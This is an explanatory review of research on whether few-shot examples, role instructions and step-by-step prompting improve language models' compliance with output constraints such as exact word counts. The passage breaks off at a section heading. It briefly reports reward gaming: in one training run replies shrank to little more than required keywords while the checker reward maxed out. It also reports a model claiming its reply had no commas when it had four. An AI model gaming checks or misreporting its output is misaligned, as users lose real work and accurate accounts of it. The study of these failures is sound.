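# How few-shot examples, role instructions and step-by-step reasoning affect whether language models obey output constraints

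## Output constraints, prompting techniques and how compliance is scored

People often give a language model an *output constraint*, an explicit requirement on the returned text that can be judged as met or not met, such as a length of exactly 100 words or a vocabulary that beginners know. *Compliance* is the share of outputs that meet their constraints, or the share of individual constraints that are met. Models comply far more often than they did in 2023, but they still miss constraints regularly. Users can change the wording of the request, or prompt, and are commonly advised to show the model examples, give it a role, or ask it to reason step by step.

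Suppose a teacher needs a short reading text for a class and writes this:

> Write a story of exactly 100 words for learners of English at level A2. The story must contain the words "bridge" and "lantern".

Level A2 is the second of six grades in the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (mastery). The prompt states a task and its constraints without giving examples, so it is a *zero-shot prompt*, the natural baseline for anything else a user might try.

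*Few-shot examples* are sample requests with answers, which the user places before the real request:

> A story of exactly 100 words at level A2 with the words "river" and "coat": (a finished story that meets all these constraints). A story of exactly 100 words at level A2 with the words "train" and "apple": (another finished story). Now write a story of exactly 100 words at level A2 with the words "bridge" and "lantern".

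A *role instruction*, or persona, is a line telling the model who to be:

> You are an experienced teacher of English to beginners. Write a story of exactly 100 words for learners at level A2. The story must contain the words "bridge" and "lantern".

*Step-by-step prompting*, which many papers call chain-of-thought prompting, is a request to write out the reasoning before the answer:

> Write a story of exactly 100 words for A2-level English learners. The story must contain the words "bridge" and "lantern". First plan the story step by step and work out how many words each sentence may have. Then give the finished story on its own.

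This last technique differs from *thinking mode*, a built-in setting in which a model trained to reason writes a *reasoning trace* before its answer. Software removes the trace before anyone checks the answer. With step-by-step prompting, the plan is part of the reply, so somebody has to separate it from the 100-word story before counting words.

*From Instruction to Output* (Zaib and Alhazmi, 2026), a survey of prompting for text generation, traces the four kinds of prompt to papers published between 2019 and 2023. According to the survey, examples show the model the pattern of the task, a role provides a framing and may also prompt some reasoning, and written-out steps help with planning an outline. The benefits it lists are mostly to coherence, style and reasoning. A story can have all of these qualities and still exceed its word limit, so evidence that a technique improves writing is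 not evidence that it improves compliance.

### Kinds of constraint and ways of deciding them

It helps to sort output constraints into five kinds, because the method of checking differs from one to another.

| Kind | Examples | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | exactly 100 words; at most five sentences | a program |
| Vocabulary | level A2; only words from a given list | a trained classifier or a judge for a level, a program for a list |
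| Required or forbidden content | "bridge" and "lantern" must appear; no mention of the weather | a program for words, a judge for ideas |
| Format | valid JSON; three bullet points; no commas | a program |
| Exact wording | a fixed closing sentence; the request repeated word for word | a program |

Researchers define these categories differently. Some count length as format, so a result for "format constraints" in one paper may include word limits that another paper reports separately.

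A program that decides whether an output meets a constraint is a *checker*. Checkers cost little to run and give the same result every time, but someone still has to decide details such as whether "well-known" is one word or two and whether "bridges" counts as "bridge". The results can be very literal. One task in *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations with output constraints, is to write a poem in which each sentence after the first begins with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the checker failed the whole reply, though a human reader might well have accepted it.

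A simple rule of this sort can't determine whether a story is at level A2. A word list can check the vocabulary, but the level also depends on grammar and sentence structure. One option is a classifier, a model trained on texts that people have already graded, which predicts the level of a new text. The classifier also makes mistakes, so a measured compliance of 80% reflects both its errors and those of the model that wrote the stories. The other option is a judge, usually a second language model that answers a yes/no question about the reply.

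*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that cover four types of constraint with 19 subtypes. The instructions combine constraints in ways that include sequences of tasks and conditions such as "if the painting shows an animal, answer in English, otherwise in Chinese". In preliminary experiments, the team found that language models judged open-ended questions well but were significantly worse at checking counts, text length and keyword inclusion, which programs check well. They therefore built a scoring method that extracts the relevant part of a reply and then passes it to a rule or to a model, depending on the question.

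The choice of judge matters even on open-ended questions. Xu and colleagues had three models judge identical replies against lists of criteria such as tone and audience. Changing the judge shifted the share of tasks that a model passed by 7.1 percentage points on average and by as much as 8.7, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Any two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of individual criteria. Because about 90% of the criteria pass under any judge, much of this agreement could occur by chance, and after correcting for that, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect). *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge, Gemma 4 31B, with human annotators and reported an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. One can therefore compare two prompts under the same judge with some confidence, but a five-point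 difference between studies with different judges may be due entirely to the judges.

### IFEval

Most research on compliance uses only constraints that a program can check, and the standard test is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 25 types of constraint, a checker for each type, and 541 prompts containing one to three constraints each. The types include word, sentence and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, JSON output, all-lowercase text, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas.

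The team appended constraints to base prompts, then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. They had a model rephrase the remaining prompts to vary the wording, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. According to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the finished set holds 834 constraints, or about one and a half per prompt.

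IFEval directly covers only one part of the teacher's request, the two required words. Its word-count constraints specify "at least", "around" or "at most" a given number of words, which is looser than exactly 100, and none of its 25 constraint types covers how difficult the vocabulary is. A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model will satisfy a request like this one.

Scoring can be strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which produces some false failures. For example, a model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then break an exact match. To reduce such failures, loose scoring also checks the reply with those asterisks removed, the first line deleted, the last line deleted, or any combination of these edits. The constraint counts as met if any of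 the eight versions, including the unedited reply, passes.

The same leniency can let real failures through. Suppose a model writes "Sure, here is your story:" on its own line, followed by a 100-word story as requested. The reply has 105 words, so it fails under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring, which seems fair. But a 108-word story also passes under loose scoring if its first line has eight words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

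The second choice is what to count. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the reply meets every constraint. *Constraint-level accuracy*, which papers often call instruction-level accuracy, is the share of constraints met across all prompts. The two choices give four scores, which for GPT-4 in November 2023 were as follows.

| GPT-4 on IFEval, 2023 | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
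| Prompt-level accuracy | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| Constraint-level accuracy | 83.6% | 85.4% |

The same replies can thus score anywhere from 77% to 85%. Papers often report only one of the four scores and call it "accuracy". *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), for example, uses the prompt-level strict score, the most demanding. Comparing results from two papers is safe only when both name the score they used.

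### Several constraints at once

Prompt-level accuracy is usually the lower of the two because a response must meet every constraint to count as correct. If a model meets each constraint with probability *q*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* constraints with probability *q* to the power *k*. The teacher's request has four constraints if we count the two words separately. A model that meets each one 90% of the time would therefore meet all four about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656). To meet all four 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 97.4% of the time.

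GPT-4's scores on IFEval fit this pattern quite well. Its constraint-level accuracy is 83.6%, and prompts contain 1.54 constraints on average. Raising 83.6% to the power of 1.54 gives about 76%, close to the measured prompt-level accuracy of 76.9%.

Independence is an assumption, and the true figure for the story could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if no reply misses more than one constraint, and 90% if all four constraints fail in the same tenth of the replies. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on 14 models, with 1,245 tasks of one to three constraints each. All 14 did better than independence predicts, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, met 60.5% of the single constraints in the three-constraint tasks. If failures were independent, it would have fully passed 22% of those tasks, but it passed 31.6%. Xu and colleagues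 suggest that some tasks make every constraint in them hard to meet, so failures tend to occur together.

This correction is small next to the overall decline. On average, the models fully passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. Each added constraint raised the chance of missing at least one, but the rate at which the models met individual constraints did not fall; it stayed between 33% and 40%. In conversations of four to ten user messages, they met constraints from the first message as often as those from the last ones.

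Constraints may also conflict, which would lower the joint rate again. "Lantern" is less common than "bridge", so a classifier that grades vocabulary may well mark down a story for A2 readers that uses it.

### Where models stand

The best models now score close to the maximum on IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 95.9% for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, then tested reworded versions of the same prompts in their own IFEval++. By autumn 2026, the best of the 151 models on LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard scored 96.8, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranked second on its developer's own figures. With a model that small near the top, the test no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

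There is also good reason to doubt that these scores reflect a general ability to follow constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) introduced IFBench, which has the same design as IFEval but uses 58 new types of constraint across 300 prompts. The constraints were attached to previously unreleased user requests, so no model could have trained on those requests. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraint types, meaning that they learned to follow those constraints but could not apply the skill to others.

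The gap alone does not prove this, because IFBench is also harder by design. It includes challenging constraints, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and these must account for some of the 53 points. Training experiments are more convincing. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on IFEval's own constraint types but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It scored consistently lower than models whose training had included the tested range.

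Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern across benchmarks, with improvement staying close to the constraints the model had practised. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on IFTrain, a set of practice constraints that accompanies IFBench. The model gained 16.0 points on IFBench and 5.2 on IFEval, but lost 0.8 points on ComplexBench and 1.8 on another benchmark that relies on judges. Training on their own set of document-writing tasks, LIFT-Train, raised the score on the matching test by 39.9 points and the scores on IFEval and IFBench by about one point each.

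The IFTrain run showed that checkers also do not measure whether the model did the task. During training, the reward for meeting constraints reached its maximum, while the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some replies consisted of little more than the required keywords. Similarly, a string of 100 easy words that included "bridge" and "lantern" would satisfy the word counter and keyword search for the teacher's request without being a story. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a milder conflict between task and constraint, in which the model must write a tiramisu recipe without using any word twice. Many models prioritize the recipe, whereas models trained on checkers tend to prioritize the constraint. Compliance can therefore rise while the text gets worse, and a study that reports only compliance cannot rule this out.

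Scores on IFBench have since risen considerably. In independent runs on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, Grok 4.3 led in late November 2026 with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. It is hard to say how much of this is general progress, because the constraints and their checkers have been public since 2025 and developers can now train on similar ones. Seven open models from 2026 scored much lower when Xu and colleagues ran them on IFBench with thinking mode off, between 28.3% and 51.0% at the prompt level under strict scoring. On their own benchmark, which spreads IFBench constraints over a conversation, the best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks.

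The hardest constraint in that benchmark requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in four of its 31 attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in two of its 31.

The October 2026 results from Goldstein and colleagues cover newer models. Each task in their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, is a request for a document on a given topic. In some tasks each constraint applies to one section of an outline, and in others every constraint applies to the whole text. The scores below are weighted averages over individual constraints, so they are closer to constraint-level than to prompt-level accuracy.

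| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

All four models do worse when the constraints cover the whole text, although those tasks contain roughly a tenth as many constraints. The teacher's story is one of these harder tasks, because its length and level constraints apply to every sentence.

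## Few-shot examples and the way a constraint is stated

An example can settle details that an instruction leaves open. The teacher's request for a 100-word story doesn't mention a title, a greeting or a line such as "Here is your story". A finished story placed before the request shows that the reply should consist of the story alone. It also shows roughly how long 100 words is, how short the sentences should be and what tone suits the class. To cover all this with rules, the teacher would have to think of each point in advance.

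The same story can mislead the model. It has a plot, a setting and an opening phrase that the teacher doesn't want repeated, and the model has to work out which features are required. If the story has 108 words, it contradicts the length rule in the prompt. Whether examples raise compliance therefore depends on what models pick up from them.

### What models pick up from examples

Some of the clearest evidence comes from models that take audio as input. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models on tasks such as transcribing speech and recognizing a speaker's emotion. Each task constrained the form of the answer, for example by requiring all capital letters, valid JSON or visible reasoning steps. The team ran the same 988 test items with and without examples. They also tested a version without the stated rule, where the model had to infer it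 from the example.

| Share of answers in the right format | Rule only | Rule and one example | One example, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 85.1% |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8% | 98.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8% | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 91.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 98.7% | 99.7% | 69.3% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5% | 98.5% | 33.8% |
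| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1% | 55.7% | 22.6% |

One example raised Phi-4-Multimodal from 60% to almost full compliance, and further examples added nothing. Every model did best with both the rule and the example. Most did worse with an example alone than with a rule alone, and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which follows stated rules very well, lost more than 60 points. This makes sense, because a single answer in capitals doesn't show whether the capitals are required or accidental. Users should therefore add examples to a stated rule rather than replace the rule with them.

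Piao and colleagues also shuffled the answers, so that each recording in the examples came with the answer to a different one. Format compliance did not change in the two models they tested this way, so the models took the form of the answer from the examples whether or not the answer was correct. Correct examples also did not make the models better at the audio tasks themselves. However, these were short answers with visible patterns, such as capital letters. An exact length is less obvious, because a model can't tell that a story has exactly 100 words without counting them.

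An example can also greatly improve performance on a text task. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories and reply with only the category name. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.525 without examples and 0.865 with one. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model could already classify the articles but needed to see the form of the answer. With eight examples, its score fell to 0.553. They attribute the drop to the longer prompt but did not test this explanation.

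Examples can also influence how long a model's answers are. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), eight worked solutions in the prompt shortened the reasoning of every model in the study. *GRAD* (2025) compared short, purpose-written examples with ones retrieved from a collection. Answers after the short examples were shorter and hit the limit of 256 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) less often. This evidence is weaker because the two sets of examples differed in more than length. Both results concern typical length and don't show that examples help a model produce an exact number of words.

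Models may also copy the content of examples. *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT usually wrote better summary points for research papers when the prompt contained more examples, but on one of the three datasets a single example worked best. The paper suggests that the test papers there may have differed so much from the examples that adding more pulled the summaries towards the wrong subject matter. *Absurd World* (2026) cites earlier findings that models follow structural patterns in examples instead of the intended rule. It probably helps, then, to vary everything in the examples except what the constraint fixes. The two sample stories in the teacher's prompt use different pairs of words but have the same length and level, which gives the model some basis for inferring that the length and level are required and the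 particular words are not.

### Three ways of stating a constraint

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats for stating constraints on written text. Its test set has 1,200 items, 400 in each format, and a program checks every constraint. The list format gives the request first, then numbered rules. The prose format includes the constraints in the wording of the request, with phrases such as "it is essential to include the keyword". The example format puts three questions with answers before the request. The team tested 18 models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because each ran with thinking mode on and off, and reported prompt-level accuracy.

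| Model | Three examples | List | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.5% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.5% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 59.5% | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 44.3% | 53.5% | 52.0% |
| Mean of all 18 | 63.1% | 57.2% | 52.2% |

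Examples scored higher than the list in 16 of the 18 models. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B. On average, examples scored about 6 points higher than the list, and the list scored about 5 points higher than prose.

These figures are weaker evidence for examples than they appear, because the comparison isn't paired. The pipeline that built the test set picked one format at random for each instruction and rewrote the instruction in that format. The 400 prompts with examples therefore contain different tasks and constraints from the 400 prompts with lists. With two separate sets of that size, GPT-4o's 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, and GPT-4o mini's half-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

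The agreement of 16 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them answered the same 400 example prompts. If those prompts happened to be easier, nearly every model would appear to benefit from the examples. The paper reports how many items there are at each level of difficulty, but not for each format separately. A chance difference in the mix of constraints could also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception. Haiku met only 49.1% of the language constraints, which include capitalizing every word, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 84.2%. If the example prompts contained more of these constraints, Haiku would do badly on those prompts even if the examples had no effect.

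The example prompts also state the rule, which is another complication. One of them asks for a script about a football coach's record and adds that the answer "must use capitalized letters for each word". The three examples before it contain the same sentence, each followed by an answer that obeys it. The closest comparison is with prose prompts, which also state the constraints in sentences. Example prompts scored higher than prose prompts in 17 of 18 models, by 11 points on average. Some of that gap may come from the extra wording in the prose prompts, many of which also justify each constraint.

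The examples have the same subcategory of constraint as the real request, but not always the exact rule. One request for capitalized words follows an example whose answer is entirely in upper case. Another prompt asks for verb forms in Traditional Chinese characters after three English answers with every word capitalized. One sample answer has 143 words when its constraint requires at least 150. If flawed examples like these still raise compliance, more careful ones might raise it further, though Ye and colleagues did not test whether the quality of the examples matters.

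The number of constraint types had a much larger effect than the format in which they were presented. MulDimIF divides constraints into content, format, language and length, and each of its four difficulty levels adds one type.

| Level | Types of constraint | Number of constraints | Mean accuracy of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 to 2 | 80.82% |
| II | 2 | 2 to 4 | 62.7% |
| III | 3 | 3 to 6 | 49.7% |
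| IV | 4 | 4 to 8 | 36.76% |

Each added type cut the remaining pass rate by between a fifth and roughly a quarter. If a model met each type 80.82% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all four about 43% of the time. The measured rate was somewhat lower, at 36.76%, possibly because the constraints interfere with each other. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) calls this a soft conflict, in which two instructions don't contradict each other but are hard to follow together. The paper concludes that compliance falls partly because of such conflicts and partly because models struggle with the growing number of instructions. On these figures, dropping one type of requirement should improve compliance more than keeping them all and changing the format.

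The advantage of a format also depends on the model's training. Ye and colleagues trained six of the smaller models on 7,906 further items from the same pipeline. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 36.2% to 88.1% overall, and the list became its best format, with 91.0% against 89.0% for examples. In the four Qwen3 models, examples stayed ahead and the list became the worst format. The gap between the best and worst formats shrank in all six models, from 8–14 points to 6.5–8.5. Developers have since released successors to all the models in the study, and this kind of training is now common, so the choice of format may well matter less for current models.

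### When examples lower compliance

Examples had very different effects in *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to undo the loss of compliance they had found with step-by-step prompting, so they took typical failures, corrected them by hand and added them to the step-by-step prompt. They used four examples for IFEval and three for ComplexBench, each with an instruction, some reasoning and an answer that meets the constraints. The table gives constraint-level accuracy on IFEval with loose scoring for eight of the 13 models.

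| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 36.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 13.1% |

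Adding examples to the step-by-step prompt helped six of the 13 models and hurt the other seven, six of them by more than 11 points. Only two models did better with both reasoning and examples than with the plain prompt. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by less than a point, and the other was a very small model that met 22.0% of its constraints.

The models alone can't explain the difference from MulDimIF, because some of them appear in both studies. In MulDimIF, Llama 3.1 70B scored almost 14 points higher with examples than with the list, one of the largest gains, but it had the largest loss here. The prompt designs differ in several ways.

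| | MulDimIF | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the real request | after the examples | before the examples |
| Choice of examples | same kinds of constraint as the request | the same four for every IFEval prompt |
| Content of each example | question and answer | instruction, reasoning and answer |
| Comparison | prompts with other tasks and no examples | the same tasks without examples |

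Li and colleagues suggest that the results were weak because the prompt had room for only a few long examples and because the examples came from the outputs of certain models, which may have introduced bias. These reasons could explain why the examples failed to help, but it is hard to see how having too few of them could lower a model's score by 33 points.

The order of the prompt is a more likely cause. The prompt starts with the user's request under the heading "INSTRUCTION", then gives the examples, each with its own instruction, and ends with a request for an answer to "the given instruction". The most recent instruction at that point is to write a hotel advertisement without commas. A model could easily respond to that instruction instead, or apply its rules to the real task. Another of the four examples is a haiku in Marathi, and a reply in Marathi to an English request would fail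 many of IFEval's checks.

Order can't be the whole explanation. On ComplexBench, with the same template and three different examples, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 60.2% to 66.8%, back to its score with a plain prompt. The content or length of the IFEval examples must therefore have contributed to the collapse. Moving the request to the end and changing nothing else would show how much of the collapse the order caused, and reading a sample of the failed replies might show this faster.

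The software that extracts the answer could also be at fault. After four long examples, a model may not lay out its reasoning and answer in the format the program was written to handle. Dwivedi and Soni had a similar problem with Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 0.256 on five-example prompts with their original extraction program and 0.785 with a corrected one. They blame wordier replies, but the original program, as printed in the paper, searches the entire reply for a category name, so it should have handled the wordy reply they quote. The cause is unclear, but the size of the error is a good reason to check extraction before concluding that examples harm a model's performance.

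Even with the corrected program, Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples. Its F1 score was 0.907 without any, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, found a much smaller loss when a compressed version of the same model classified news in Ukrainian. Its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.9%, or by five articles out of 204. Nine of the ten models that gave valid answers in this test improved with examples, and the mean change was a gain of 24 points.

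Ovcharov also tried to separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of their length, since they made the prompt five to eight times longer. Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and compared how far each moved the model's internal state. For Llama 3.3 70B, random text produced 79% of the movement that real examples produced, so the model was reacting mainly to a longer prompt. Models whose internal state responded more to the content of the examples tended to gain more accuracy from them (a rank correlation of 0.65). This correlation covers only ten models, so it is suggestive at best, and the random-text test measured internal states, not accuracy. When Ovcharov then prevented Llama from drawing on the examples as it answered, accuracy rose to 59.3%, again a difference of a few articles.

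Both studies concern classification, where the answer is a single label. They show that a model can do worse with examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much worse a 100-word story would be.

### Checklists and prohibitions

A user who has no good examples can still change how the prompt states its constraints. Lists had a 5-point advantage over prose in MulDimIF, but as with the advantage of examples, the comparison is weak because the two formats used different tasks. Both Gemini 1.5 models did better with prose.

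Ye, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering*, tested a more elaborate list, a checklist prompt that tells the model to break down the request, list every requirement, write the response and then mark each requirement as met or not. They used Inverse IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that go against a model's habits, such as giving a deliberately wrong answer or writing code without comments, and had a language model judge the results. DeepSeek V3.1 got 60.4% right with the checklist, 54.2% when it had to sort the requirements into JSON fields, and 43.8% with a simpler breakdown. These percentages fit 29, 26 and 21 correct replies out of 48, so the checklist's lead over JSON is three tasks.

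They also tried labelling the requirements as critical, important or secondary. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 80.0% to 67.5% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 77.1% to 68.8%. The samples were again small, but the result doesn't support the idea that ranking the constraints helps.

On a larger set of up to 500 tasks, the checklist beat the unmodified instructions in all five models. The gain was 20.7 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 7.6 for o3 Pro, 6.1 for Qwen3-32B, 4.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper reports an average gain of 10.06 points, but that is the sum of the five gains divided by four. The correct mean is about 8.0, or 4.9 without DeepSeek.

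This can't all be credited to the list format, because the checklist prompt also makes the model analyse the request and check its own work. As with step-by-step prompting, the extra text becomes part of the reply, so the teacher would have to remove it before counting words.

Rewording alone seems to do little when a constraint goes against what a model usually does. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports compliance above 99% for coding rules that matched how the models usually write code. Compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that conflicted with it, and the drop was the same however the prompt encoded the rule. Rules of the form "use X" appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y", which the paper attributes to the model having to suppress something it would otherwise write.

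*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a document-drafting system that kept opening its answers by restating the requirement it was supposed to address. Rewording the prohibition never worked, but giving the model a procedure did. The model writes the first sentence, deletes everything that came from the requirement, and starts again if nothing specific remains. The two most common forms of restatement fell from 35 and 37 of 144 openings to 2 and 0 of 44. The paper also warns that naming an unwanted construction in the prompt can make it more concentrated in the output.

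The same approach would suit many prohibitions in a writing task. For example, instead of telling the model to avoid difficult grammar, the teacher could ask for short sentences in the present or past simple. That instruction specifies what the model should write and what a checker should look for.

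## Role instructions

A role such as "You are an experienced teacher of English to beginners" contains no requirement that a checker could test. It changes the text indirectly, through whatever the model associates with such a teacher. People add roles mainly because they expect an expert to give a better answer. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended starting prompts with "Act as a", and identifies 21 research papers that used roles to improve task performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and at least three had no comparison without a role, so the early support for the practice was weak.

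A role can also replace instructions that the user would otherwise have to write out. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of asking for feedback "like a professor", which implies certain criteria and a certain depth of reasoning. The teacher's role could similarly lead to simpler words and shorter sentences. But a teacher's handout often includes a title, a list of new words and questions about the story, and a reply with these extras no longer has exactly 100 words.

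A case from Ji and colleagues shows this kind of conflict. A user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and said the response must not contain commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. When given the role of "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation of the pattern's parts and a note on how to use it. These additions contained four commas, so the reply failed. In the note, the model said that the pattern had no commas, as requested, so it had applied the rule to the pattern but not to the text around it.

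### Compliance with and without a role

To measure how common such failures are, Ji and colleagues collected real conversations in which a user had assigned a role and then asked for something substantial. They rewrote each request with and without the role, and added the same one to three constraints to both versions. The constraints came from IFEval, and its official code checked whether the responses met them. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist" in a request for Python code to predict sepsis. Both versions asked for exactly eight sentences and a fixed closing phrase. Each of the eight models answered about 1,340 pairs.

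The table shows prompt-level accuracy with strict scoring. The last column gives the change in expert depth, which a judge model scored from 1 to 5 using a checklist for each task.

| Model | Without role | With role | Change in points | Change in expert depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | −30 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | −29 | +0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.5% | 55.6% | −29 | +0.96 |
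| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.3% | 53.2% | −27 | +0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | −27 | +0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | −25 | +0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | −20 | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −17 | −0.01 |

Every model lost at least 17 points of compliance when given a role. Ji and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between expertise and reliability, which fits six of the models. The exceptions are Llama-3.3-70B, which lost the most compliance and gained almost no depth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers did not change in depth and became slightly less complete as working documents. Larger models did not lose less compliance. Within the Qwen family, the loss grew from 25 points in the smallest model to 29 in the largest, because the score without a role rose faster than the score with one.

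The role reduced compliance most for constraints on the body of the text: required keywords, forbidden words, the number of times a keyword appears, and length. Constraints on the parts around the body, such as a title or section labels, were less affected. A banned word or a sentence limit restricts everything the model writes, while a title only has to be added once. Fixed closing phrases were also among the most affected constraints, which is a little surprising because they too sit outside the body. Perhaps models in a professional role tend to add a note or an offer of help after the phrase. The paper describes these differences only in words, so one can't tell how much compliance fell for any single type of constraint, such as a length limit.

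All the constraints in the teacher's prompt apply to the body of the text. This evidence suggests that the role is more likely to make the model miss the word count or the two required words than get the layout wrong.

### Whether longer replies explain the drop

Replies with a role were longer, so they had more room for commas and forbidden words. Ji and colleagues tested this explanation with a regression on about 33,000 checks of single constraints. The odds ratio for the role was 0.124. Odds are the chance of meeting a constraint divided by the chance of missing it, so a model that meets a constraint 90% of the time has odds of 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Adding the role would cut these odds to about 1.12 (9 × 0.124), which corresponds to 53% compliance (1.12 ÷ 2.12).

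Adjusting for the length of the first reply gave an odds ratio of 0.127. In the example, compliance would again fall from 90% to 53%, so length seems to explain almost none of the effect. The drop was also large in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose replies grew much less than those of the Qwen models.

However, pooling all the constraints could hide an effect of length. Extra text makes a model more likely to break a limit of "at most 100 words" but less likely to miss a minimum of 300 words or a required keyword. These effects would partly cancel out in the regression. A separate regression for each type of constraint would be more informative, especially for users who need an exact length.

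The odds ratio of 0.124 also implies a larger effect than the accuracy scores do. The eight models averaged 82% without a role and 56% with one, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.29. A ratio of 0.124 would have lowered the average from 82% to 36%. Counting single constraints instead of whole prompts doesn't remove the difference. Part of it may be statistical, since a regression that accounts for how hard each task is can give a more extreme ratio than a comparison of averages, but the paper doesn't describe the regression in enough detail to check this. It is therefore safer to judge the size of the effect from the accuracy scores and to use the odds ratios only for the comparison before and after the adjustment for length.

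### Other explanations for the drop

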